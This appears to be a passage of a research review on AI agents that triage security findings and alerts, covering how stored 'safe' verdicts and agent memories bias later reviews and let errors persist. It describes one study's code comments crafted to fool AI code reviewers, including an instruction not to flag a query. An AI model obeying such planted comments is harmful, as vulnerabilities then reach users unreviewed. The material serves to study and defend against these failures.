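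Semgrep believes that developers start to ignore a tool when as little as 10 to 30% of its output is noise. The company concludes that "reducing noise for developers is worth a few false negatives", because developers who trust the tool will fix more real problems overall.

*Announcing an AI AppSec engineer that users agree with* (Li, 2025) reported that Semgrep's tool cut the number of findings by about 20% immediately and by up to 40% after a week. One large customer then improved on the basic filter by a factor of 2.8 after adding five memories, though a later Semgrep post gives the number of memories as two. Semgrep's data on more than 6.5 million findings showed that the average reduction had reached 60% by August 2025, and the company estimated that the tool saved 30 minutes for each finding it handled.

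*Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers* (Li and Jayaram, 2025) describes a Semgrep tool that dismisses a finding only when it is confident. Li and Jayaram accept that dismissing a real vulnerability is much worse than leaving a false positive for someone to read. As the models improve, Semgrep keeps accuracy at 95% or more and lets the tool dismiss a larger share of findings, so the number of wrong dismissals can grow even though accuracy doesn't fall. If 5% of dismissals are wrong, a tool that dismisses 200 of 1,000 findings makes 10 mistakes, and one that dismisses 600 makes 30.

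This is a good reason to let an AI system dismiss findings, but a weaker reason to keep its memories forever. In Semgrep's example, a single memory dismisses 580 findings. An administrator who spent 10 minutes a year confirming that memory would lose almost none of the time the memory saved.

### What user agreement measures

Semgrep reports that users agree with its tool 96% of the time, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they give its suggestions. This shows that customers find the tool useful, but the remaining 4% is not the share of real problems it misses.

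Suppose the tool dismisses 600 of 1,000 findings and 96% of those dismissals are correct. The other 24 are real problems. At the same 96% agreement rate, the tool would have missed 24% of the real problems if the 1,000 findings included 100 of them, but 8% if they included 300.

Semgrep's publications use 96% for two different measures. In the company's January 2025 test, its researchers judged more than 2,000 findings themselves. The tool's verdicts matched theirs for 96% of the findings they considered real, but only 41% of those they considered harmless. Semgrep's later documentation gives 96% as the share of the tool's false-positive verdicts that are correct.

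The share of real problems a tool misses can differ considerably from the share of its dismissals that are wrong. An earlier round of the January test found agreement of about 91% on real findings, 25% on harmless ones and 55% overall, which implies that around 45% of the findings were real. Out of every 1,000 findings with that mix, the improved tool would have dismissed about 225 harmless ones and 18 real problems. Those 18 would have been 4% of the real problems but about 7% of the dismissals.

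In that early round, user feedback suggested that users agreed with the tool over 90% of the time, while Semgrep's own researchers agreed with it only about 55% of the time. Most of the gap came from harmless findings that the tool had called real, so the gap doesn't mean users had overlooked many vulnerabilities. Semgrep suspected the feedback was biased because users had to type a command to give it, and disappointed users may not have bothered. The company has since made rating easier, but users still choose whether to respond.

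A person who rates a dismissal may also make the same mistake as the tool, because they see its verdict and explanation first and may not search the rest of the repository. If the verdict follows a memory they wrote, they will probably agree with it. Ratings can also become outdated. A user who correctly approved the dismissal of the thumbnail warning would still count as agreeing eight months later, after the import had made the script dangerous.

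No maker appears to have published an error rate for stored dismissals over time. Maring and Qian, in *Using LLMs to filter out false positives from static code analysis*, report that Datadog tested its filter on the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of test cases with known answers. Instructions tuned to remove more false positives risked missing real issues, and Datadog chose a compromise with "strong" detection rates, but Maring and Qian give no numbers. Even with numbers, a benchmark of fixed test cases couldn't show how the error rate of dismissals changes over time.

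In the closest published result, GitHub gave Copilot's code reviewer memories from earlier tasks, including many from abandoned work. Precision rose by 3%, and recall, the share of real problems that the reviewer finds, rose by 4%. These memories were facts that agents had saved about each repository, though, and GitHub doesn't report separate results for dismissals.

Semgrep records when each memory was created and every verdict that refers to it, which is much of the data needed to estimate how fast dismissals go stale. Its researchers could start by re-checking recent dismissals that relied on year-old memories.

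## Experiments: how an earlier "safe" verdict changes the next one

Researchers can count the wrong dismissals that an agent's memory could preserve by giving agents findings whose true status the researchers already know. They can also attach a "safe" verdict to the same code and see whether the next reader misses more problems.

### How often agents dismiss real vulnerabilities

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran three agent programs on three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat) and gave them findings from static scanners. The agents could open the code before deciding whether each finding was a real vulnerability or a false positive. Most of the test cases came from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a planted vulnerability and 1,325 without one.

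SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was the best combination at removing false alarms. The scanners had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs, and the agent cut that to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it finished reviewing, or 22%. It correctly dismissed about 1,220 programs, so roughly one in five of its dismissals was wrong. That share would be lower for most scanners' output, where real problems are rarer than in this benchmark.

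The miss rate varied enormously with the type of weakness.

| Weakness | Real problems dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie without the "secure" setting | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

An agent can usually settle an injection finding by following the data from the user's input to the command. It has to know whether an algorithm is too weak for its purpose to judge a finding about encryption. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may have treated some real problems as best-practice advice, or assumed protections that didn't exist. Such misses are probably systematic, so the same agent would repeat many of them if it looked again. A team could reasonably let this agent store dismissals of injection findings while sending cryptography findings to a person.

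Results on real projects depended heavily on the model. In a sample of 50 findings from Java projects, GPT-5 with the OpenHands agent recognised 93% of the false positives but dismissed 12 of the 18 real problems it judged. DeepSeek Chat with the same agent dismissed none of the 19 real problems but recognised only 39% of the false positives. On another 50 findings, from C and C++ projects, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed one of 28 real problems.

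The prompt mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 without an agent also dismissed one real problem in the C and C++ sample, but it dismissed nine with a prompt modelled on one from an earlier study. These samples are small, and newer models may do better. A miss rate measured for one model, prompt and type of finding may not apply to another.

### Alerts closed after an empty search

Agents did worse on security alerts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario and gave an agent 1,247 alerts one at a time, 225 of them related to the attack. The agent could search the surrounding logs before dismissing each alert or escalating it to an analyst.

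The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and the researchers compared five common ways of organising its work. The simplest, a single pass with at most three searches, did best overall but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2%. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but would have had only about nine misses in common if their errors had been independent.

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came after investigations that had retrieved no records. One approach, ReAct, uses the result of each search to choose the next. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. Some of these attacks may have left fewer traces. Even so, an empty result shows only that one query matched nothing. The web-shop agent's search for code that called the thumbnail script happened to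 be sound, but a search for a misspelt name would also have returned nothing.

The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though no one may look at a dismissed alert again. With four of the five approaches, they made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which is instructed not to close an alert just because it finds no corroborating events. It can dismiss an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless explanation or if the alert's own contents show no sign of an attack. One model investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other approaches.

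The rule about missing corroboration is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it separately from AIDA's other features. The extra reviewers don't seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating model alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. In the main test, the deciding model overturned 31 proposed verdicts. All 31 were escalations of harmless alerts, so none of the reversals caught an attack that the investigating model had proposed to dismiss.

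The 3.1% may also make AIDA look better than it is. Two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones in the sample, so an agent could do very well by flagging every alert from those two rules. In a second scenario with different attacks, AIDA missed only one of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

### The same code with a verdict attached

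In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier verdict adds to these errors by asking eight models to judge identical code with different labels. In one pair of prompts, they said that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. In a softer pair, they said that the code had passed or not passed its security checks. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, their repaired versions, and 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Java and Python code.

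They measured susceptibility as the absolute difference in recall (the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags) between the two labels, divided by the model's recall with a neutral prompt. For earlier verdicts, susceptibility averaged 23.5% across models. For example, if a model flags 60 of 100 vulnerable functions with a neutral prompt, a susceptibility of 23.5% means that the number it flags differs by about 14 between the two labels.

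That figure overstates the effect of a stored dismissal alone, because it includes the effect of the VULNERABLE label. Compared with no label, the explicit SAFE verdict lowered recall on the C and C++ functions by 18 points for Qwen3 Coder and 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Saying only that the code had passed its checks lowered recall by about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

Some models reacted differently. GPT-5.2 hardly responded to the SAFE label, and it flagged fewer vulnerable functions after reading that an analysis had called them VULNERABLE. Mistral Small 3 flagged slightly more after the explicit SAFE verdict but fewer after the softer version. A team would have to test its own model and wording to know what effect a note has.

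#### Willingness to flag

The labels changed how readily the models flagged code, but barely changed their ability to tell vulnerable functions from repaired ones. When the label changed from SAFE to VULNERABLE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the repaired ones. Across all the cues Shahriar and colleagues tested, including statements about who wrote the code, a one-point rise in correct flags came with a rise of about one point in false alarms. A SAFE label usually makes the model flag less code, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems.

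Some reliance on earlier verdicts is reasonable, because a verdict from a scanner that is usually right is evidence. In the experiment, the researchers attached both labels to vulnerable and repaired functions, so the labels carried no information, but the models had no way to detect this. Most stored dismissals are probably right and do carry information. It is a mistake, though, to treat an old verdict as independent support when it rests on the same evidence as the new one, or on evidence that no longer holds.

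The labels also had more influence on harder cases. Explicit verdicts shifted recall by about 20 points for weaknesses that require reasoning about what the program does, such as a division by zero, and by about 13 points for weaknesses with recognisable patterns. In a comparison without any cue, four models had lower recall for the weaknesses that require reasoning. A stored dismissal may therefore have the most influence on the problems the first reviewer was most likely to miss.

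### Notes that make a claim about the code

Unlike a bare SAFE label, many stored dismissals make a specific claim that the model can check, such as "a framework already protects it". *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models treat claims of this kind, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. The study covered eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits, each of a single function.

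The researchers built a static analyser that listed risky operations in a function, such as reading an item from an array. For each operation, it noted which checks the code had already made and which it hadn't. They then showed the models the same functions with up to six different sets of notes.

| Notes shown to the model | Version of the function |
|---|---|
| None | Both |
| All true notes | Both |
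| True notes about the operations that the repair affected | Both |
| True notes about other operations | Both |
| False assurance: the missing check exists | Vulnerable |
| False alarm: the check that the repair added is missing | Repaired |

A model could refute the false notes by reading the function. One note claimed that line 12 checked a value before the program used it, but line 12 was only a return statement. Liu and Gao compared each set of false notes with true notes about the same operations, so the differences don't come merely from having notes or from pointing at a particular line.

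Showing all the true notes changed accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. False assurances had a larger, harmful effect. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances. Detection also fell significantly in four of the seven models added later, by 13 to 19 points.

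The 19-point losses are the extreme cases. When Liu and Gao combined the separate sets of functions they had tested each model on, deepseek-chat lost 8 points on average, and so did another model, qwen-plus. They hadn't planned this combined analysis, but it uses many more functions per model than the individual tests.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and sometimes raised it. With true notes, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions. With notes falsely claiming that the repair was missing, it cleared 79%, often because it went to the line in question and found the check.

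#### Measuring the direction of the error

Accuracy alone can hide how much a model relies on its notes. If a model already flags almost every function, a false alarm can hardly make it flag more, and a false assurance may not stop it from flagging a function. False assurances did not seem to affect qwen-plus on the first set of functions, but it lost 11 points on another set.

Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts toward what the notes claimed, compared with true notes about the same operations:

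assurance shift = P(SAFE with false assurance) − P(SAFE with true notes)

alarm shift = P(VULNERABLE with false alarm) − P(VULNERABLE with true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift covers vulnerable functions, and the alarm shift covers repaired ones. The asymmetry is positive if models follow false assurances more than false alarms, and zero if they follow both equally.

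The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. False assurances raised the probability of a SAFE verdict by 0.11 on average, and false alarms lowered the probability of a VULNERABLE verdict by 0.06. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven models. No outside party recorded the date of the prediction, but repeating the test on new models makes a chance result much less likely.

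This result seems to conflict with the idea that an earlier verdict raises or lowers the model's general suspicion, which would move verdicts about equally in both directions. The results probably differ because of what the models could verify. A SAFE or VULNERABLE label names no line of code, so it can only make the model more or less suspicious. A note about a missing check directs the model to a particular line, where it can find out that the note is wrong.

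#### Why assurances receive less scrutiny

The models' written answers support this explanation. The deepseek-chat model disputed 80% of the sets of false alarms but only 28% of the sets of false assurances. It often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to another operation. However, qwen-plus disputed assurances somewhat more often than alarms.

Most of the difference in the audits seems to come from whether the model checks the claims, not from whether it can. To test whether false assurances are harder to refute, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to do nothing but check the claims. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Difficulty still played some part, possibly because refuting a false assurance requires establishing that a check is absent instead of finding one that exists. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm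 for 48 functions but every false assurance for only 36.

People have a similar weakness, called automation bias. They tend to rely too heavily on automated aids, so they follow wrong advice and overlook problems the aid doesn't flag. Liu and Gao suggest that an assurance gives a model a reason to stop looking, but they note that other explanations also fit. For example, training that rewards a model for agreeing with its users might also make it more likely to accept a statement that its work is already done.

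Stored dismissals are assurances, so these models would tend to read them less carefully. A model that read "The scripts under tools/ may be reachable from the server" would have a reason to search for the import. The actual note, "Only developers run the scripts under tools/", makes that search look unnecessary.

### Remedies for too much trust

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The table shows how many percentage points each one added to the detection rate for vulnerable functions under false assurances. The results are for deepseek-chat unless the table names another model.

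| Change to the audit | Functions | Gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | First set | 18 |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | New set | 8, not significant |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | First set | 11, not significant |
| Remove all assurances | First set | No effect |
| Print the cited line of code beside the note | First set | No effect |
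| Judge without notes, then reconsider with them | Development set | 5 |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold refuted ones | Development set | 6 |
| Judge without notes, then reconsider with checked notes | Development set | 6 |
| Check claims in a separate call and show which ones the code contradicts | Development set | 13 |
| The same separate check | Final test | 12 |
| The same separate check, with qwen-plus | Final test | 6, not significant |

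Instructions to be sceptical worked less well on new functions. Presenting assurances as claims to verify seemed to work very well on the functions used to choose it, but the gain shrank to 8 points on new ones. After that, the researchers developed further remedies on one set of functions and ran a final test on another. A company that tunes its agent's prompt on a few dozen known mistakes could easily overestimate how much the prompt helps.

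Printing the cited code next to each note had no effect, even when the code plainly contradicted the note. The model used the contradiction only when asked to check. Linking a stored dismissal to its evidence makes a re-check easier, but the link may do nothing if the agent is free to ignore it.

Removing every assurance didn't help either, and it lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true. Correct assurances had evidently helped the model find vulnerabilities elsewhere in the function. An agent that ignored all its old dismissals would lose this useful information along with the mistakes.

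#### Checking in a separate call

The most effective remedy uses two model calls. The first receives the code and the claims, and has to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quote the lines that decided the verdict. The second performs the audit, using the notes and a list of claims that the code contradicts. In the final test, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus.

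The deepseek-chat result is convincing because Liu and Gao fixed the method and the prediction before running the test. The gain for qwen-plus could be due to chance. The remedy also lowered that model's detection of vulnerable functions by 5 points when the notes were true, although this loss was not statistically significant either.

Removing misplaced trust may not explain all of the gain. On the functions in the final test, deepseek-chat found 66% of vulnerabilities after the check, but only about 60% when it had true notes about the relevant operations. Every false assurance in the experiment hid a real vulnerability, so a statement that the code contradicted the note strongly hinted that the code was vulnerable. In practice, a stored dismissal may give a wrong reason for a finding that is harmless anyway, and the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the remedy would cause in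 such cases.

The separate check doubles the number of model calls. At the prices Du and colleagues reported for judging a warning, the extra call would usually cost a few cents at most. The check also needs access to the right evidence. The functions in the experiment contained the lines that refuted the notes, but the thumbnail script doesn't contain the import that made it dangerous. A checker given only the script should mark the claim "Only developers run the scripts under tools/" as unclear. It would have to search the repository to refute the claim.

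### Comments that failed to fool reviewers

Reassuring statements don't always mislead models. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added comments designed to hide their flaws. A typical comment contained a claim that the security team had approved a database query and an instruction not to flag it. Across eight models, the comments lowered detection rates by at most 4 percentage points and raised them by at most 5, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 95% to 94%.

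The source of the claim may explain part of the difference. A comment comes from someone with access to the code, possibly the person who wrote the vulnerability. In their prompt, Liu and Gao described the notes as coming from an analysis that was exact for the function's code. A stored dismissal is more like those notes, because the agent's own software supplies it.

Thornton's programs were also easier to judge. They were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and Thornton confirmed that static scanners could detect each flaw. The five commercial models found at least 89% of the flaws without comments, whereas deepseek-chat, without notes, found only 45% of the vulnerable functions in Liu and Gao's first set. Easier programs can't be the whole explanation, because three open-source models found only 53 to 72% of Thornton's flaws, and the comments didn't significantly lower their scores either.

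The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as a detection if it contained any one of the expected keywords. A model that repeated the words "SQL injection" from a misleading comment could get credit for finding the flaw. Thornton checked 14 answers for this and found one case. The test also included no harmless programs, so a model that flagged everything would have received a perfect score. With 100 programs, the test would probably have revealed a loss of 10 points, but it could have missed a smaller one, such as the 8-point average that Liu and Gao found.

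The two studies agree on some practical questions. Both found that removing information can hurt. In Thornton's test, deleting all comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection from 93% to 89%. Thornton also gave the models findings from a static scanner and asked them to verify each one. Detection rose to 97%, and the models caught 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed before. This fits Liu and Gao's evidence that models do check specific warnings.

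The studies differ on whether sceptical instructions help. Thornton's comments caused 14 new misses under an ordinary prompt, but four when the prompt told the models not to trust comments. These numbers are too small to outweigh the failed replication in Liu and Gao's study, but such a warning is easy to add and may reduce the misses that comments cause.

### A model reading its own earlier answer

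These experiments test a single function or short program with a statement attached, and the model reading the statement didn't write it. An agent with memory reads notes that it wrote itself, often about a whole repository. These notes cover only findings that once looked harmless to the same model, so a wrong note is likely to concern a problem that this model finds hard to see. Stored dismissals could therefore cause larger losses than those measured so far, or smaller ones if the agent can search for evidence that contradicts them.

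A test outside security suggests that models stick to their own answers when they can see them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see its first one and 33.2% of the time when it couldn't. The model changed its answer more often when the researchers displayed a wrong one, so simple copying doesn't seem to explain the difference.

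Keeping an answer is good if the answer is right, so these rates don't measure how much accuracy the model lost. They do suggest an easy precaution, hiding the old verdict until the agent has reached a new one. Liu and Gao tested a version of this in which the model judged the code before seeing the notes, and it gained only 5 points against false assurances. But those notes came from an analyser, so the test doesn't show whether hiding a model's own verdict would help more.

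In the alert study, two of the five approaches made the agent review its own verdict within the same session. With Self-Refine, the agent criticises its verdict and may revise it. It changed 95 verdicts, of which 16 had been wrong and 79 right. With Chain-of-Verification, the agent asks and answers its own checking questions. It changed 157 verdicts, correcting 25 errors and introducing 132.

The two reviews introduced different kinds of errors. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification changed verdicts about equally often in each direction, but the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. So a model that sees its own verdict doesn't always keep it, but the revised verdict can be worse. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it had already read. Tsegai and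 colleagues conclude that a review needs a separate context and, when something important is missing, another search for evidence.

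## Experiments: how errors persist in an agent's memory

Each experiment in the previous section ended with a verdict. An agent with memory also saves its verdict, so one mistake can lead to others. Suppose the web shop's agent keeps its past cases and retrieves similar ones when a new finding arrives. An error could then spread in five steps:

1. The agent reviews the warning about tools/thumbnail.py. It overlooks a nightly server job that runs the script and dismisses the warning.
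2. It saves a record of the case. It may also save a lesson, such as "Only developers run the scripts under tools/."
3. A month later, the scanner flags tools/resize.py, which the same job runs. The two cases look alike, so the memory software retrieves the first one.
4. The agent follows the earlier example and dismisses the new warning without looking for code that runs the script.
5. It saves this dismissal too. The next session retrieves two cases that agree, although the agent investigated only one of them.

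A record describes what the agent did in one case and what resulted. A lesson is a general rule that a model infers from such records. Many stored dismissals are lessons, and several of the experiments below compare keeping lessons with keeping only records.

### Copying from similar cases

Xiong, Lin and colleagues ran this loop with three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Each began with 100 or 180 example cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. For each task, the software retrieved one to four similar cases. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

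The researchers varied what the agents stored after each task. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent got right.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only cases with a correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

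Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored every case than when they stored nothing. The three agents scored about 26, 18 and 3 percentage points lower when they stored every case than when they stored only correct ones. The smallest drop was for the agent that classifies network traffic, which is the closest of the three to security work. It can label traffic as harmless, so its wrong records may have included dismissed attacks, but the study reports only overall accuracy.

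The more a new task resembled a retrieved case, the more the agent's answer resembled the old answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agent copied, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A second test with the driving agent is more convincing, because the researchers retrieved the same cases but replaced the agent's old answers with the correct paths. The agent then succeeded more often under every storage rule, so errors in memory had been causing some of its new errors.

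The gap between the two versions kept growing when the agent stored every case or every case a model approved. It closed when the agent stored only good answers. Errors can also do harm without accumulating. When the researchers corrupted the starting examples and didn't let the agent add any, its performance still fell quickly within 500 tasks.

They also tried deleting records that the agents rarely retrieved. When memory held only correct cases, this shrank the stores by 60 to 83% and changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The method saves space but is a poor way to find errors, because a wrong record that keeps matching new tasks is retrieved often and so isn't deleted.

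### Lessons that return after deletion

Deleting a wrong lesson may not remove its influence, because the log still records the actions it affected. A model that later draws lessons from the log may infer the same wrong rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. At the web shop, an administrator might delete the note about tools/ but keep the logged sessions in which the agent followed it. A model summarising that log could easily write the note again.

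Wang and colleagues built an agent that stores records of past tasks but not the lessons drawn from them. Before each task, the agent looks up similar past tasks, and a selector chooses whether to show it the raw records or have a model turn them into advice. The advice can be a set of useful actions or a plan, both drawn from successes, or a list of warnings drawn from failures. The selector favours whatever has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. After the task, the agent saves the record and the outcome and discards the advice.

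The researchers tested this design on simulated household chores, online shopping and elementary science tasks, with three open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. These are the average success rates after the last round:

| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Records, with advice discarded after use | 59.9% |
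| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

An agent with no memory averaged about 41% success, and stored lessons improved on that. But adding stored lessons to the records lowered success by about 4 points. The best design also used lessons for some tasks, as temporary rules and plans inferred from records. The harm therefore seems to come from storing lessons rather than from inferring them.

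These designs differ in what they keep, but also in that only the first has the selector. A more direct comparison used the same method of writing advice and changed only whether the agent discarded the advice or stored it for later tasks.

| Model and task | Discarded | Stored | Gain from discarding | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 | 29.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 | 33.3% |
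| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 | 36.0% |

Discarding the advice helped in all four cases. With Llama-4-Scout, storing it eliminated the entire benefit of memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next kept most of the benefit whether the advice was stored or discarded, so the size of the harm depends heavily on the model.

#### How strong the evidence for reproduction is

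The comparison shows that storing lessons can do harm, but it doesn't show that deleted lessons come back, because the agents may have reread bad lessons that were still in memory. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues traced each new lesson to the records behind it, and then to the older lessons in the agent's context when it produced those records. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks.

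In most of the six settings examined, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks. Error reproduction could explain this, but so could a simpler mechanism. An agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks. Those lessons would then be flagged even if they were correct, and so would new lessons drawn from the same tasks.

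Nobody checked whether the newer lessons repeated the older ones' mistakes. The paper gives no group sizes, and Wang and colleagues did not verify the totals against the detailed logs. They describe the result only as an association. Their own design would not rule out repeated mistakes either, because temporary advice can still affect the records the agent keeps.

#### Screening lessons before storage

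Wang and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, assess each lesson before the agent stored it. On the shopping tasks, this raised the lessons-only agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to the agent that normally discards its advice lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a strong model's approval evidently didn't make a lesson worth keeping. The paper gives no margin of error, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

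In another small test, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks that involved operating apps. It succeeded on 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. With wrong lessons, it completed only about one task fewer than with none. Most of the difference between correct and wrong lessons therefore came from the help the correct ones gave, which is a reason not to discard lessons indiscriminately.

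### Correcting the conversation or the store

Someone who notices an agent's mistake can correct it in the conversation, in the stored memory or in both. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these repairs in 15-turn conversations about topics such as a user's preferences, plans and routines. At the third turn, they replaced the assistant's answer with one that contained a false statement. Three turns later, they restored the conversation, the memory or both to an error-free state.

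They then asked direct questions about the false statement and measured how much more often the assistant repeated it than in a conversation that never contained the error.

| Repair | Extra answers with the error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Correcting the memory removed much more of the error than correcting the conversation, but only correcting both removed nearly all of it. A developer who tells the web shop's agent that the thumbnail warning is real has corrected only the conversation. The next session will load the note about tools/ again unless someone also changes it.

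The researchers tested these repairs on a single model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They excluded conversations in which the false statement never reached memory. They could restore an error-free state because they had created the error themselves. A security team would first have to work out which notes and records the mistake had affected.

The same study suggests that an error can stay in an agent's memory after it has mostly disappeared from the agent's ordinary answers. One turn after the false statement was made, the statement raised the share of ordinary answers containing the error by 58 percentage points. Eleven turns later, the effect was only 4 points. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions. An agent that has stopped repeating a mistake in its reports may therefore repeat it when a relevant finding comes up.

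How long the error lasted also depended on how the memory worked. One version rewrote a single summary after each turn, and the error gradually dropped out. Another stored every turn as a separate entry, and the error stayed throughout. This is a disadvantage of raw records, although a stored error does no harm if the software never retrieves it.

### What rewriting does to correct memories

Rewriting memory can remove correct information as well as errors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask the solver to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update a set of written lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles.

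Some of the decline was probably due to chance, because the researchers had chosen puzzles the model had already solved. But when the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so chance can't be the main cause. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten repetitions, which probably gives a fairer estimate, average success fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

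To find out which part of the updating caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could access or change while it wrote new lessons.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| See old lessons but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

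Preventing edits gained about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons gained another 20. In these figures, seeing the old lessons did more harm than rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging single step. This supports part of the idea of error reproduction, that existing lessons can make new ones worse. The effect is more direct here than the one Wang and colleagues propose, because the model read the old lessons as it wrote.

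The decline also occurred with more capable models. In another test, a coding agent worked through a series of puzzles with full control over its own memory. With GPT-5.5, accuracy started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. The other two models also peaked and then declined, one to its starting level and one below it.

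Every solution in the main experiment was correct, so it measured what summarising loses, not how mistakes spread. Summaries lose, among other things, the conditions under which a lesson holds. Zhang and colleagues compared a memory built up over a sequence of 15 science tasks with fresh memories for each task. According to a model's labels, the shared memory gathered overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast. An agent that tidies its notes could overgeneralise dismissals in the same way. It might merge three notes about individual scripts into one about their folder and omit that someone had checked only those three.

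Raw records were not always better. On tasks operating apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74% of the time with one method of storing lessons and at most 70% with raw records. Records also pile up, and an agent can read only so many. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to condense what they store, but they want the agent to do this selectively and keep the original evidence.

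### From one failure to a general ban

An agent can also overgeneralise from a single result. In *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents search for the most useful half of a dataset for training another model. After each training run, the agent records the score and its conclusion. In one task, classifying cells by type, the agent had filtered the examples by confidence. When it also rebalanced the cell types, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent concluded that rebalancing doesn't help, and that conclusion stayed in its memory and kept it from trying rebalancing again.

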